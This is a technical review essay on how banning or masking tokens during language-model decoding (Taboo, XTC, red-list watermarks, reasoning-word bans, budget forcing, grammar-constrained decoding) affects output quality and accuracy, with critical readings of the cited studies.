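On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the mask can block the answer letter itself, which makes the scores an artefact of the masking. At i = 1, a model that ranked the right letter first on every question would score about zero because the mask would block that letter each time, while a worse model that always ranked it second would get full marks. At higher values of i, the mask can block all four letters, so whichever letter the model eventually produces is close to arbitrary. Retention on MMLU sometimes rose as the mask widened.

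Scores fell less on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and the base and tuned versions differed little. At i = 1, the base Llama-3.1-8B retained 53% and the tuned one 45%. Kamijo and colleagues attribute the relatively high scores to the freedom of ordinary language. But the answer to a trivia question is usually a name, and the mask blocks the name's first token much as it blocks the letter in MMLU. The model then has to find an alias or spell the name with different tokens. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from blocking the answer, and that part is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

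The clearest evidence comes from a control experiment in which Kamijo and colleagues masked the top two candidates in the middle of words rather than at word starts. On 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. The tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 1%, compared with 81% when the mask applied at word starts, even though the word-start mask added far more surprisal. Once a model has written the first half of "multiplied", only one ending will fit, whereas at the start of a word it often has several options. The harm therefore depended less on how much surprisal the mask added than on whether any of the remaining tokens would fit.

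### Excluding top choices only when there are several

The second method, XTC, waits for the model to have more than one plausible option. p-e-w (2024), in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)*, proposed it in August 2024 as an addition to open-source software for running language models, to make writing more creative and break up clichés. It has two settings, a probability threshold τ and an intervention rate ρ:

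1. List every token whose probability is at least τ.
2. If the list has fewer than two tokens, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, with probability ρ, remove every token on the list except the least probable one, and renormalise.

Users can protect tokens such as line breaks and the end-of-text marker. XTC then removes no tokens at any step where it would have removed a protected one.

In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Weidmann invented it, but Roush designed and ran all the experiments. Roush and another co-author had also worked on min-p, whose reported advantages disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues re-analysed the data. An independent replication of the XTC results would be useful.

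On creative-writing prompts, XTC raised the proportion of distinct word pairs by 11% to 15% and cut repeated three-word sequences by 27% to 47%. Random noise can also improve scores like these. Setting the temperature to 1.3 raised the proportion of distinct pairs in Gemma 3 27B from 0.61 to 0.74. Human judgments of the text are better evidence of quality.

In a crowdsourced test, 150 workers compared 100 pairs of texts from Gemma 3 27B, with three workers judging each pair. They rated the XTC text more creative in 62% of comparisons and the ordinary text more creative in 21%. For general quality and fluency, they rated the XTC text equal or better in 84%. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o, rated the XTC text less repetitive, and their ratings showed no clear change in overall quality. But each model judged only 24 pairs, and the confidence interval for Opus includes a drop of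 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

Blocking likely words at moderate settings only slightly reduced how well the model followed instructions. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.2% normally and 79.5% with ρ at 0.5. A temperature of 1.15 increased diversity by about the same amount but lowered the score to 72.4%. However, the crowd workers rated text from a stronger setting, ρ at 1, and Weidmann and colleagues give no IFEval score for that setting. So it isn't clear that a single setting can make the text more creative and still keep the model following instructions well.

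The limits were much lower for tasks that require exact output. The pass rate on code fell significantly once ρ went above 0.15, and the safe limit for extracting structured data was 0.20. Weidmann and colleagues advise using XTC mainly for open-ended writing and list mathematical reasoning among the tasks it can harm.

### Confident and divided predictions

Two invented distributions show why the methods behave so differently. In the first, the text so far ends with "Barack", and the model gives "Obama" 97%, the runner-up 1%, and the rest of the vocabulary 2% combined. In the second, a story could continue in several ways, and the model gives the three most likely tokens 45%, 30% and 15%, and all other tokens 10% combined.

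| | Confident prediction | Divided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo at i = 1 | Takes a token that had 1% (6.6 bits) | Takes a token that had 30% (0.6 bits) |
| XTC with τ = 0.1, ρ = 1 | Changes nothing | Leaves the token that had 15% (1.6 bits) as the new favourite |

When the model is divided between several words, XTC is harsher than Taboo because it skips past the runner-up. But XTC does nothing when the model is confident. With τ at 0.1, the most likely remaining word must have a probability of at least 10%, so the blocked favourite can have had at most 90%. Replacing the favourite with that word therefore raises surprisal by at most log₂(9), or 3.2 bits. Taboo has no such limit, and the increase is largest at steps where the model had only one good option.

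XTC also intervenes less often than Taboo. In test runs by Weidmann and colleagues, it was active at about 40% of steps, and on average only about 1.5 tokens reached the threshold. Taboo acts at almost every word start, including those where grammar or arithmetic determines the word.

XTC does not touch the tail, so renormalisation makes the tail larger. In the divided example, XTC removes 75% of the probability, which raises the surviving leader from 15% to 60% and the tail from 10% to 40%. Plain sampling would then draw from the tail four times in ten, but a cutoff such as min-p prevents this. When Weidmann and colleagues combined the two, repetition fell further and Opus's average rating rose from 8.15 to 8.32 out of 10.

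A token that passes the threshold is plausible according to the model, which is enough for a story but not for a program. Suppose a model gives the right variable name a probability of 85% and a wrong one 12%. Both pass a threshold of 10%, so XTC removes the right name, and the wrong one rises to 80% when the remaining probabilities are rescaled. This is probably why settings that improve fiction make code worse.

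The choice of task therefore explains part of the contrast between the two papers. Kamijo and colleagues did not test Taboo on stories, and Weidmann and colleagues did not test XTC on GSM8K. XTC would probably do less harm on GSM8K than Taboo, because it doesn't alter the steps where the model is most confident, but its results on code suggest it would probably still do some.

### Watermarks that ban words at random

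A watermark is a statistical signal in generated text that lets software recognise the text as machine-made. Some watermarks are also vetoes, though unusual ones, because they block tokens at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a simple version called the hard red list. At each step, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and forbids every red token.

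Anyone who knows the procedure can rebuild the lists and count the red tokens in a text. Human writers don't know the lists, so about half their tokens are red. By chance, about one 16-token passage in 65,000 would contain no red tokens.

This ban is fairly mild where many words would fit. About half of the probability remains, a divergence of about one bit, and some good word is almost certain to be green. The rule fails on predictable text. In the "Barack" example, if "Obama" is green, the ban changes almost nothing. If it is red, only about 1.5% of the probability remains, and the model has to write something strange. Because the list depends only on the previous token, a watermark that bans "Obama" after "Barack" does so every time.

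Kirchenbauer and colleagues use this same example to explain why they prefer a soft red list, which adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token instead of forbidding red ones. When one token is almost certain, a small bonus to the others rarely changes the choice. With δ at 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as probable relative to each red one, but the probability of a red "Obama" drops only from 97% to about 89%. The bonus is still large enough to make the watermark detectable over a longer text. In passages of around 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards, the detector identified 98.4% of the watermarked text. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised.

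A large enough bonus makes a soft list work almost like a hard one. In *Look It Up* (November 2026), Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk hide an identification number in texts as short as a product review. Each bit of the encoded number determines which half of the vocabulary gets a bonus of 6 at one step, and the software then picks the token with the highest score. A token in the other half loses to any favoured token with at least a four-hundredth of its probability. If "Obama" had a probability of 97% but was in the other half, it would lose to a favoured runner-up at 1%.

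Janas and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate about 7,000 texts with the watermark and about 7,000 without it, then measured the texts' perplexity with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it.

### Why higher perplexity need not mean worse text

The rise in perplexity means that a typical token was about 1.2 bits harder for Gemma to predict. Some rise was inevitable, because the bonus makes Llama choose tokens to which it assigns lower probabilities, and another model trained on similar text will tend to assign them lower probabilities too. The measurement confirms that the watermark moved the text away from Llama's most likely words, but it doesn't show whether the new words were worse. The endless halving in the Taboo experiment might score very well on the same measure, since a loop is easy to predict once it has started.

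Janas and colleagues report perplexity only because it is customary in the field. They also found that the watermarked texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the ordinary ones. They then had a judge model choose which of two product reviews or social-media posts seemed more authentically human. It chose the watermarked one in 54% of the 200-token pairs and the ordinary one in 43%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the watermark, because the ordinary texts were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and the watermarked ones used greedy decoding.

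A text can sound authentic and still be false, so a judge of authenticity could miss factual errors. For example, one of the watermarked samples that Janas and colleagues reproduce credits the blues singer Lead Belly with a song written in the 1860s, before he was born. Llama 2 7B may well make such mistakes without a watermark, so this example doesn't show that the watermark caused the error.

Scores on actual tasks are more informative, and they don't follow perplexity closely. *MarkTune* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which perplexity and similar measures failed to predict how much a watermark would hurt a model's performance. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes watermarks trained into the model itself, which raised perplexity by about 0.9 to 1.9 while scores on three benchmarks stayed within about two percentage points of the original.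 *BiMark* (2025) reports that the soft red list lowers task scores modestly, and by more as the bonus grows. A standard translation score fell from 21.4 to 19.6 as δ went from 1 to 2.

Blocking likely words seems to harm factual accuracy more than fluency. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) tested watermarks on medical text in *Factuality Beyond Coherence* and found that accuracy often suffered more than coherence. They note that the most predictable tokens in such text are often medical terms. If a watermark displaces one of these terms, the sentence may still read well but name the wrong disease.

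Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, measured this loss under tighter control. They asked each model 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and compared its accuracy with and without a watermark. The table shows results for the soft red list on Llama 3.1 8B, at a strength where the detector catches 90% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts.

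| Setting | Perplexity | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.45 | 0 |
| Soft red list | 12.98 | 12.9 |
| Soft red list with DoLa | 2.84 | 9.6 |
| Soft red list that spares factual tokens | 6.20 | 2.4 |
| The same, with attention restored to the facts | 5.35 | 0.9 |

DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones, brought perplexity most of the way back to normal but recovered only a quarter of the lost accuracy. Exempting tokens that carried facts, such as names, dates and numbers, from blocking recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. It also left perplexity more than twice as high as DoLa did, so ranking the two remedies by perplexity alone would have put the less accurate one first.

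The size of these losses is less certain than the comparison between remedies. Ye and colleagues also tested Gumbel-Max, a watermark that uses a secret key to pick tokens but preserves the model's probabilities when averaged over keys. It should correct about as many answers as it spoils. Scores still fell by 3.7 points, so something else in the set-up, perhaps the way they adjusted the strength of each watermark, may have added to all the losses.

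Their experiment also separates the immediate effect of a veto from its later effects. When the software spares a factual token, any remaining error at that point must come from the prefix. These errors increased with the length of the text, and after about 70 tokens they outnumbered the errors prevented by sparing factual tokens. Ye and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. As the watermark altered more of the ordinary words, the model gave less attention to the passage containing the answer. Replacing "meeting" with "session" is harmless by itself, but after enough such changes the model becomes more likely to get the date of the meeting wrong.

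## Can a model recover after a forced word, and can a ban improve its reasoning?

The loops in the Taboo experiment and the growing errors in watermarked text suggest that a forced word can do harm long after the model has written it. The total harm depends partly on how many of these errors the model repairs. If each forced word has a 1% chance of causing an error and the model repairs none, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of texts with 100 forced words stay intact. If the model repairs half of the errors, the risk of lasting damage per word falls to 0.5%, and about 61% of texts end up intact.

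This arithmetic assumes that every word carries the same, independent risk, but real risks probably cluster. If a tenth of the texts had a 10% risk per word and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but about 90% of texts would have no errors. The calculation also counts a text with one error the same as a text with twenty, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one error causes others.

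### Exposure bias

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. When it generates text, the prefix also contains its own tokens, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many expected it to make generated text worse as errors accumulated. A veto could add to the problem by putting words in the prefix that the model would rarely have chosen.

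*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how a small model trained on Wikipedia continued human-written prefixes and prefixes it had generated itself. Human prefixes improved three standard quality scores by at most 0.3%, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the prefix. Shuffling the words of the human prefixes lowered one score by roughly 6% to 9%, but the model recovered as it kept writing.

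These scores measure overlap with real text, so they show that fluency recovers but not that accuracy does. In one fluent sample, the Australian air force officer Frank Headlam flies Japanese Zero fighters just after the war, which is almost certainly false.

Newer models also learn from their own outputs during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This should reduce exposure bias, but a veto can still create prefixes that are unlike both human text and the model's usual output.

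### When one false claim leads to another

A model may repeat or defend an early mistake even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, and the models then justified their answers with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The wrong answer already in the text apparently led the models to make claims they could otherwise recognise as false.

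Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect claim by claim in long factual answers. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter one. After an unsupported claim, those rates were 1.08 and 1.71 times as high, which works out to about 80% and 50%. The bigger model was more accurate in both situations, although a mistake made a larger difference to it. These rates don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

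Hard topics could also produce runs of false claims. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can cover both easy and obscure material. In another experiment, a stronger model scored the candidate tokens just after a false claim, and the software suppressed those whose scores differed by an unusual amount between the two models. This prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors, so many of them were avoidable, at least with help from a better model.

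*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that past errors also cause new ones in long, repetitive tasks. Hiding all but the most recent turns from Gemma 3 12B improved its performance significantly, but this only works when the task doesn't depend on the older turns. Prompting models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that past errors stopped causing new ones when the models used their thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering. This result is encouraging for errors in earlier answers, but a veto can also put an error in the reasoning itself.

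### Errors inside the reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted bad passages at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. The passages were empty rambling, solutions to an unrelated question, solutions to a slightly altered version of the right question, or incorrect solutions to the right question. The main tests covered maths, science and programming, and used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

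Every type of passage lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. Yet when Yang and colleagues asked the larger models whether an unrelated passage was helpful, the models almost always classified it as unhelpful. Larger models were not better at recovering. After a short unrelated passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after such passages. In 28, the model continued with the wrong topic. In 29 of the 30, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check a detail of the irrelevant problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was an incorrect solution or a full-length solution to an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached only about half its normal level.

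A whole inserted passage is a much larger disturbance than one forced word. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a forced word by changing a single digit in the result at the end of otherwise correct reasoning. They gave this altered reasoning to several models as their "previous thought". On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao were fully misled, while o3-mini was not misled at all. Six problems are too few to rank the models, but they show that one wrong token can override a calculation the model can do.

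Models also make damaging choices without interference. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for these choices in seven small open-weight models solving maths problems. From each position in a solution, they generated 64 continuations and measured the share that reached the right answer. A "cliff" is a token at which this success rate drops sharply. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. It recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic.

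Of 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32% still reached the correct answer. This isn't quite a repair rate, because a cliff usually leaves some chance of success. But it suggests that recovery is common, though far from guaranteed, at least in models of this size.

### Banning the token that ruins an answer

If one token can ruin a solution, banning it should help. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B. It defined a critical token as the first one after which none of 64 continuations was correct and the solution never meaningfully recovered. In one problem, replacing the critical token "owed" with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

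Lin and colleagues masked each critical token and let the model continue from that point. About 30% of single attempts now succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

Going back a step would produce some of this gain even without a mask. Suppose the critical token has probability p and always leads to failure. If the model succeeds 30% of the time with that token masked, an unmasked restart from the same point succeeds (1 − p) × 30% of the time. When p is 0.8, that is 6%. The mask therefore helps most when the critical token is very likely.

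Ko and colleagues tried the restart without a mask. On one set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first cliff, compared with 23% when it restarted just after it.

They also report that between 38% and 82% of cliffs, depending on the model, were the model's top choice. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of cliffs were tokens with a probability above 99%. Almost every continuation that starts just before such a token includes it, so the true success rates before and after it can differ by at most one percentage point. A cliff requires a drop of at least 18 points, so these cliffs can't be real. They are probably noise from estimating success with only 64 continuations at each of many positions. Better evidence comes from the 25% to 42% of cliffs where alternatives to the top choice also had substantial probability.

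Neither method can guide a model while it answers a new question, because both need the correct answer and dozens of continuations per token. Reading a wrong solution is not a reliable way to find the critical token either. In 65% of the wrong solutions to one set of problems, human annotators had marked a different token as the error.

### Discouraging changes of direction

Other researchers have banned whole classes of words they suspected of harming reasoning. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that early reasoning models often switched to a new approach before finishing the current one. In over 70% of wrong answers, judge models identified at least one approach that could have worked.

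Their remedy subtracts 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each new approach, which divides the words' odds by about 20. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%, a gain of less than a third of a problem. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

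On problems from earlier years, extending the penalty from 600 to 700 tokens lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 37.1%. Such a large difference between similar settings suggests that part of the gain on the 2024 problems may be noise. *SmartSwitch* (2025) argues that the harm comes from switching approaches too hastily and too often, and that models still need to be able to abandon an approach that has failed.

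Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words throughout the reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B used 31% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%, but on the 2024 problems its accuracy fell by two points. So the ban saved computation without clearly improving the answers. The models still checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B verified its solution but no longer derived the same algebra five times.

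Under the ban, smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 percentage points on the 2025 AIME. Wang, Feng and colleagues blame distillation, since these models had learned to reason from examples full of the banned words, while the 32-billion-parameter model had learned by reinforcement. But the distilled models were also smaller, so the comparison can't show whether distillation or size caused the loss. The difficulty of the test also matters. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised similar words in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and found almost no loss on MATH500, a generally easier test. The penalty also shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens each.

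### Blocking the end of thinking

Reasoning models end their reasoning with a special token before they answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked this token and added "Wait" in its place, which pushed the model to continue reasoning. They call this method budget forcing. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected this to three after "Wait" was added.

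The method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains levelled off after six interventions, and blocking the token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A smaller comparison, with two interventions per answer, separates the effect of the ban from that of the added word.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
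|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Block the end token | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Block it and add "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Block it and add "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The ban alone never helped, and accuracy fell by more than two points on two of the tests. Any benefit came from the added word.

Later tests found smaller or less consistent gains. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu (2025) added "Wait" to the answers of four other models and measured their average accuracy on the 2024 AIME. After two additions, three models had gained about two to three percentage points, and the fourth, a distilled model that already scored 77.8%, had not changed. Most answers stayed the same, and some switched from right to wrong and back. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), one model did well with up to six additions but declined at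 eight, and another got worse throughout.

Training can also remove a model's ability to benefit from extra thinking, and making it write more may not restore that ability. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on maths, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. The trained model rarely used much more than that, even when allowed 64,000. They then replaced its end-of-thinking token and answer with "Wait", up to four times. With the larger allowance, this did not change accuracy on the AIME, but raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on a programming test. The original model remained about 30 points ahead on the AIME.

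### When a ban helps

Let V(x) be the chance that an answer ends up correct if the next token is x. Suppose a mask bans token a, which has probability p(a), and q gives the renormalised probabilities of the remaining tokens. The ban changes the chance of success by

p(a) × (Σ q(x)V(x) − V(a))

The term in brackets is the average result after a replacement minus the result after the banned token. A ban helps when this difference is positive, however likely the banned token was. The token's probability affects only the size of the gain or loss.

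For a critical token, V(a) is close to zero, so almost any replacement is an improvement. Blocking the end of thinking did not help until the researchers also supplied a better replacement. Where a ban improved accuracy, the banned token led to worse continuations than its replacement, so its probability was a poor guide to its value. The researchers chose those tokens because they knew or suspected this. Taboo instead blocks whichever word ranks first, which is usually a good word in a maths problem that the model can normally solve.

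## Why does blocking one token at a time distort the whole output?

The effect of banning a token depends on where its replacement leads, but masking takes very little account of that. Software that enforces a format by masking removes a token only if no valid output could begin that way. It therefore keeps a token even if the only valid output it leads to is absurd, just as it keeps one that leads to thousands of good outputs. So although rescaling the remaining probabilities (renormalisation) is the smallest possible change at each step, the complete outputs can appear in badly wrong proportions.

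True conditioning gives the right proportions. You could get them by letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the valid results.

### Five-bit strings

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrated the problem with binary strings, and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that is easy to work out by hand. A model writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 32 strings have the same probability. The constraint accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1.

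There are 17 valid strings, all equally likely, so true conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. With a mask, both bits are allowed at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time. If the first bit is 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, while each of the other 16 has a probability of 1/32.

Park and colleagues saw this happen in Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they masked its output to fit the same constraint, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the mask steered so many of them to 00000.

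### The missing factor

To get the proportions right, the software needs to know how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid output. Let h(x) be the chance that the model, writing freely after token x, would finish with something valid. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given that the output ends up valid is

p\*(x) = p(x)h(x) / Σ p(y)h(y)

where the sum runs over the allowed tokens. The correction multiplies each token's probability by its chance of a valid ending, then renormalises. Mathematicians call this a Doob h-transform.

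In the example, a model that has written 0 has a 1/16 chance of adding four more zeros, so h(0) is 1/16. Every string that begins with 1 is valid, so h(1) is 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is

(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17

An ordinary mask in effect sets h to 1 for every allowed token, which gives the correct distribution only when all the allowed tokens have the same h. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that, at a single step, the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. For the first bit, that limit is log₂(16), or 4 bits, and the actual divergence is about 1.1 bits.

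Computing h exactly is rarely practical. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program code, the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient solution, even when the language model is very simple. Practical methods have to estimate h or work without it.

### Why improbable outputs gain the most

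Over a whole output s, the divisions by the retained mass, α, multiply:

masked probability of s = p(s) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

True conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, the total probability of all valid outputs. With a mask, the divisor depends on the output and is smallest where the mask removed the most probability along the way. For the string 00000, the mask keeps only half of the probability at each of the last four steps, so it multiplies the string's probability by 16, while the probabilities of strings that begin with 1 stay the same.

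This distortion can be worse when the model is confident in a forbidden token. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model that writes AA, AB, BA or BB with equal probability, and a ban on AA. True conditioning gives each of the other three a probability of one third. A mask gives AB a half, because every output that begins with A must then continue with B. Suppose instead that after A, the model gives another A a probability of 99.99%. Under true conditioning, AB would appear about once in 10,000 outputs, but the mask still produces it half the time. If the model is confident in an allowed token, the mask changes very little.

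*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic case in which a model has to complete a line of Python that finds the rank of a matrix. The model gives `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.4%, but the installed version of PyTorch no longer includes that function. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has a probability of 19.2%, and an unrelated function, `matrix_power`, has 0.2%.

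The mask lets the model write "matrix" because some valid function names begin that way. Once the text reads "matrix_", the mask removes "rank", which the model gives a probability of 99.59%. Only poor options remain, and the probability of `matrix_power` rises to 57.7%, while the correct function stays at about 20%.

This error occurred because the mask was applied too late for the model to use a good alternative. The ban still allowed that alternative, and the model had given it a fairly high probability, so an unreliable tail was not the cause. Late masking probably also explains much of the collapse in accuracy when Kamijo and colleagues blocked tokens in the middle of words.

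### How large the distortion is

Nie and colleagues measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which can be at most 1. The distance between masking and true conditioning was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. In a toy model, bracket strings averaged 5.9 characters under masking and 2.8 under true conditioning.

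The researchers chose these artificial formats because they could list every valid output and calculate the right answer. Nobody can do that for a format with long free-text fields, so the size of the distortion there is less certain.

Step-by-step masking is nevertheless the usual method. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that the main open-source tools use it and that, as far as they know, OpenAI's interface does too. They add that it doesn't guarantee a valid output within a length limit. A model could keep writing opening braces, each of them allowed, until it runs out of tokens.

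### Starting again after a failure

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to get true conditioning. The model writes without a mask, and the software discards invalid outputs until it gets a valid one. The five-bit strings take about two attempts. But if every token has a 2% chance of breaking a rule, a 200-token output is valid only 1.8% of the time, so getting a valid one takes an average of about 57 attempts. For the bracket strings, Qwen3-8B's chance of writing a valid one was about one in ten million.

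Park and colleagues proposed a method called ASAp, which uses earlier outputs to improve later ones. It produces the first output with an ordinary mask. After each output, it lowers its estimates of h based on how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way. After it produces 00000, its estimate of h(0) drops to the true value of 1/16, so the next output has the correct 1/17 chance of being 00000.

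ASAp's estimates become exact in the limit, but they can converge very slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 programs from Mistral-7B for each of a set of small programming tasks. On a task that combined names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On a task that turned names into initials, however, ASAp produced only 69 correct programs and masking produced 363, because ASAp converged slowly and the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely output.

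### Running many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids repeated attempts by developing many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. Each step has three parts:

1. Add a token to every particle, usually with an ordinary mask.
2. Give each particle a weight. With an ordinary mask, this can simply be the retained mass at that step.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some disappear and others are copied.

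With 1,000 particles in the five-bit example, about 500 begin with 0. At each of the next four steps, these particles get half the weight of the others. By the end, about 59 of the 1,000 are 00000, which is the correct share.

The main drawback is that the model has to process every particle. With only a few particles, all the good beginnings may disappear before it becomes clear that they are better. Dang and colleagues reduce the number needed by training a much simpler model to imitate the language model. They can calculate exactly how likely the simpler model is to reach a valid ending, and they use that probability to choose better tokens in the first place. In their tests on function calls, keyword-based writing and database queries, this method needed significantly fewer particles to approach true conditioning. It works only for constraints that a finite automaton can check, which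 excludes unlimited nesting.

### Going back part of the way

AdapTrack can return to earlier tokens without discarding the whole output. At each step, it checks which next tokens are forbidden and updates h for the prefixes that led there. It then rechecks every earlier token, keeping each with a probability equal to its new corrected probability divided by its old one. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so it has a 0.9% chance of staying. In the five-bit example, the probability of beginning with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17.

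Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on four code models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows, for each test, the model with the largest relative gain over masking. All scores are for a single greedy attempt.

| Test | Model | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, artificial prompts | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Renamed functions, code from GitHub | StarCoder2 7B | 29.8% | 41.4% |
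| HumanEval programming problems | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP programming problems | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 60.0% | 63.9% |

On the artificial prompts, AdapTrack ran the model 20% to 60% more times than masking did, a modest increase for gains of this size. But AdapTrack cannot repair a mistaken veto. StarCoder2 scored 56.7% on MBPP with no constraint and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the limitations of the program that checks the code for type errors.

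Approximately Aligned Decoding uses a similar rule, but reconsiders earlier tokens only after the model has chosen a forbidden one. It therefore needs fewer checks, but its output only approximates true conditioning. Melcer and colleagues tested it with 25 prompts that asked Mistral-7B for short texts avoiding a particular vowel. One of four AI researchers rated each text without knowing which method had produced it.

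| Method | Quality (1–5) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary mask | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 4.2 |

Masking often produced misspellings. When the letter "i" was banned from instructions for tying a tie, the model wrote "unches" for "inches". ASAp usually reached its limit of 2,000 model runs after only a few words, which explains its low score. Approximately Aligned Decoding produced texts nearly as good as the unconstrained ones, even though it never used a forbidden letter and every unconstrained text did. So most of the damage in the masked texts came from masking rather than from avoiding a vowel.

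The benefit is smaller when a veto rarely applies. Melcer and colleagues also used the method to stop StarCoder2 15B from generating names of nonexistent functions. With it, 31.6% of programs passed their tests, compared with 30.8% under masking.

### Learning the correction in advance

Many services use the same grammar for thousands of requests, so it makes sense to estimate h once and reuse it. Özgü and colleagues published a method for this in August 2026. They sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model for each grammar and record which are valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the next token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks where the output stands in the grammar. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the predicted chance of validity to each allowed token's logit.

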